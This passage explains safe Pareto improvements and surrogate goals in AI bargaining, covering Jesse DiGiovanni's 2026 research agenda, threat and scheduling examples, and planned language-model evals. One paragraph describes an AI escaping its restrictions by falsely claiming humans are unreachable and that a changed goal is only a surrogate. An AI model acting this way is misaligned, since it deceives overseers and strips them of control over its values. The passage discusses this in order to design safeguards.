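| 0.75 | 2.75 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The fallback protects a target that faces a threat, but it also removes the threatener's risk. A threat would otherwise be profitable only if the target paid more than one time in five, but with the fallback any chance of payment makes it profitable. Yudkowsky's rule of giving in just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable therefore no longer works. A target that would otherwise have been left alone could then face a threat and lose 4, whether or not it paid. The belief assumptions rule out a threatener making its threat only because it saw the target's offer.

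DiGiovanni proposes a repair in which the target would offer the fallback only to a program that doesn't bargain harder against players who renegotiate. In the ransom game, this would exclude a threatener that threatens only targets that offer a fallback. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed it formally.

Even a repaired offer depends on precise information about how the other program would have behaved. Agents may prefer to rely on cruder information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because responding to finer details could make them exploitable. An agent that has opted out of SPIs might then make higher demands of everyone who uses them.

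### The 2026 agenda

These open problems make up a large part of the research agenda that DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to the center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the agenda appeared in April, following a February 2026 workshop on how AI companies could make SPIs more likely. The agenda focuses on SPIs and calls for differential progress on cooperative commitments, much as the Cooperative AI Foundation's funding criterion does for cooperative capabilities in general.

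DiGiovanni expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would probably use SPIs without outside help. But earlier systems, or the people directing them, might close off that option first, a risk DiGiovanni calls lock-out. Even a modest reduction in this risk could be worth the effort, because a conflict between the advanced systems could do great damage.

Lock-out can happen even if nobody tries to prevent an SPI. Suppose developers strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, in order to keep its goals stable. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems plausible for a system that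 applies the exception honestly. But a system trying to escape its restrictions would have a reason to claim that humans were unreachable and that its new goal was only a surrogate, so the exception would need reliable checks on both claims.

An AI that hastily binds itself to a crude demand may leave no room for renegotiation later, but waiting can also be a mistake. SPIs may be harder to arrange when one agent commits before the other, and surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A general instruction to delay all commitments, meant to keep such options open, could therefore rule them out.

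An agent may also be able to use an SPI but have no reason to. It might fear that other parties will bargain harder once they know it is willing to use one, whether or not they do so themselves. Or each party might insist on a different SPI. The 2024 theorem deals with all these problems under its own assumptions, but DiGiovanni wants to know what happens without those assumptions. Unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, although this needs further checking. Another question is whether surrogate goals could reduce the need for verification, since other agents might find it easier to check that an AI's goals have changed than to work out how it would have bargained otherwise.

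### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

Even if an SPI does not itself change demands, people may make higher demands because they know the SPI is coming. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences.

The meeting example shows how this could happen. Suppose assistant 1 has to choose between always demanding slot 1 and always accepting slot 2. It thinks that assistant 2 will give way with probability *q* and will otherwise insist on slot 2. Accepting slot 2 is worth 1 to the first person in either case. The value of demanding slot 1 depends on what follows a clash:

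- without renegotiation, it is 3*q*
- with a fallback to slot 3, it is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Without renegotiation, assistant 1 should demand slot 1 only if *q*, the chance that assistant 2 will give way, is more than one third. With renegotiation, it should demand slot 1 whenever *q* is above zero. If *q* is 0.2, the fallback therefore leads assistant 1 to demand slot 1 when it would otherwise have accepted slot 2. If assistant 2 then insists on slot 2, they meet in slot 3. The first person still gets 1, but the second gets 1 instead of 3.

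A token game avoids this problem because it converts all the payoffs together, whereas the renegotiation program improves only the outcome of a clash.

The second person therefore has reason to ask for some assurance before taking part. DiGiovanni considers two possible conditions. Both require that the SPI itself leave each agent's demands unchanged, and each adds a requirement about how the agent chose those demands:

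| Condition | The agent makes the same demands as it would have made if... |
|---|---|
| Participation independence | the other party had not taken part in the SPI |
| Foreknowledge independence | it had known, before choosing its demands, that the other party would not take part |

An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other party takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other party wouldn't take part.

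Assistant 1 is in the same position. Once it has submitted its program, it demands slot 1 whether or not assistant 2 renegotiates. This satisfies participation independence. Assistant 2 gains nothing by opting out, because the second person would then get 0 instead of 1. In the 2024 model, participation independence holds automatically because the players choose their programs independently and renegotiation keeps the original demands. Participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are together enough to make each player willing to take part.

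But assistant 1 fails foreknowledge independence, because it would have accepted slot 2 if it had known that assistant 2 wouldn't renegotiate. If the second person could credibly announce this in advance, assistant 1 would accept slot 2 and the second person would get 3. Participation independence may therefore be too weak when people can influence each other before choosing their demands.

DiGiovanni says some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but the precise argument for it is still unclear. One advantage is that an AI that satisfies it won't demand more from parties that refuse to use SPIs, and so won't make conflict with them more likely. The condition also favours adopting a surrogate goal early. Oesterheld argued in his reply to Kovařík that an agent that already has the goal has no reason to become more reckless. DiGiovanni presents both definitions as provisional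 and wants to find realistic cases where the difference between them matters.

### Testing models and automating the research

The agenda also proposes testing whether current language models would lock out SPIs. Some tests would check whether models make or recommend commitments incompatible with SPIs, including at a user's request, and whether they overlook an SPI when it would clearly help. Others would check whether models can recognise an SPI, reason correctly about other parties' incentives and look into alternatives before making a high-stakes commitment. DiGiovanni plans to start with simple conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and eventually to more realistic simulations.

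The Center on Long-Term Risk could share the results with safety teams at AI companies. But training models to avoid lock-out could have large unintended effects on how they bargain, so DiGiovanni wants to focus on narrow, unambiguous mistakes. These may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and it is uncertain how much tests on today's models can show about later ones. The tests could also show whether giving models good explanations of SPIs is enough to improve their behaviour.

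The plans for a second set of tests are more restrictive. The Center on Long-Term Risk is building a benchmark to measure how well AI systems can do research on SPIs. Tasks include spotting where a document confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", finding errors in theoretical claims, and reproducing results that the group hasn't published. The group mainly wants to learn which research tasks it can safely delegate to AI. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported from experience that models were mostly poor at this kind of reasoning, even when given substantial background material, though they helped with some tasks and might improve quickly.

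For now, DiGiovanni plans to keep this benchmark internal instead of offering it to AI companies as a training target. The stated reason is that better conceptual reasoning is dual-use. A model that can find the flaw in an argument about SPIs may also be better at conceptual work unrelated to cooperation. Keeping the benchmark private gives up a chance to make models better at SPI research to avoid speeding up a more general capability.

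The agenda produced some first results within months. By the summer of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its initial tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs. A guide by DiGiovanni (2026), *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, covers the testing process, the next steps and which kinds of behaviour count as unambiguously bad. The Center was still building the research benchmark and said that very limited capacity was holding back progress. It scheduled a four-week online course for August to train more people to work on SPIs.
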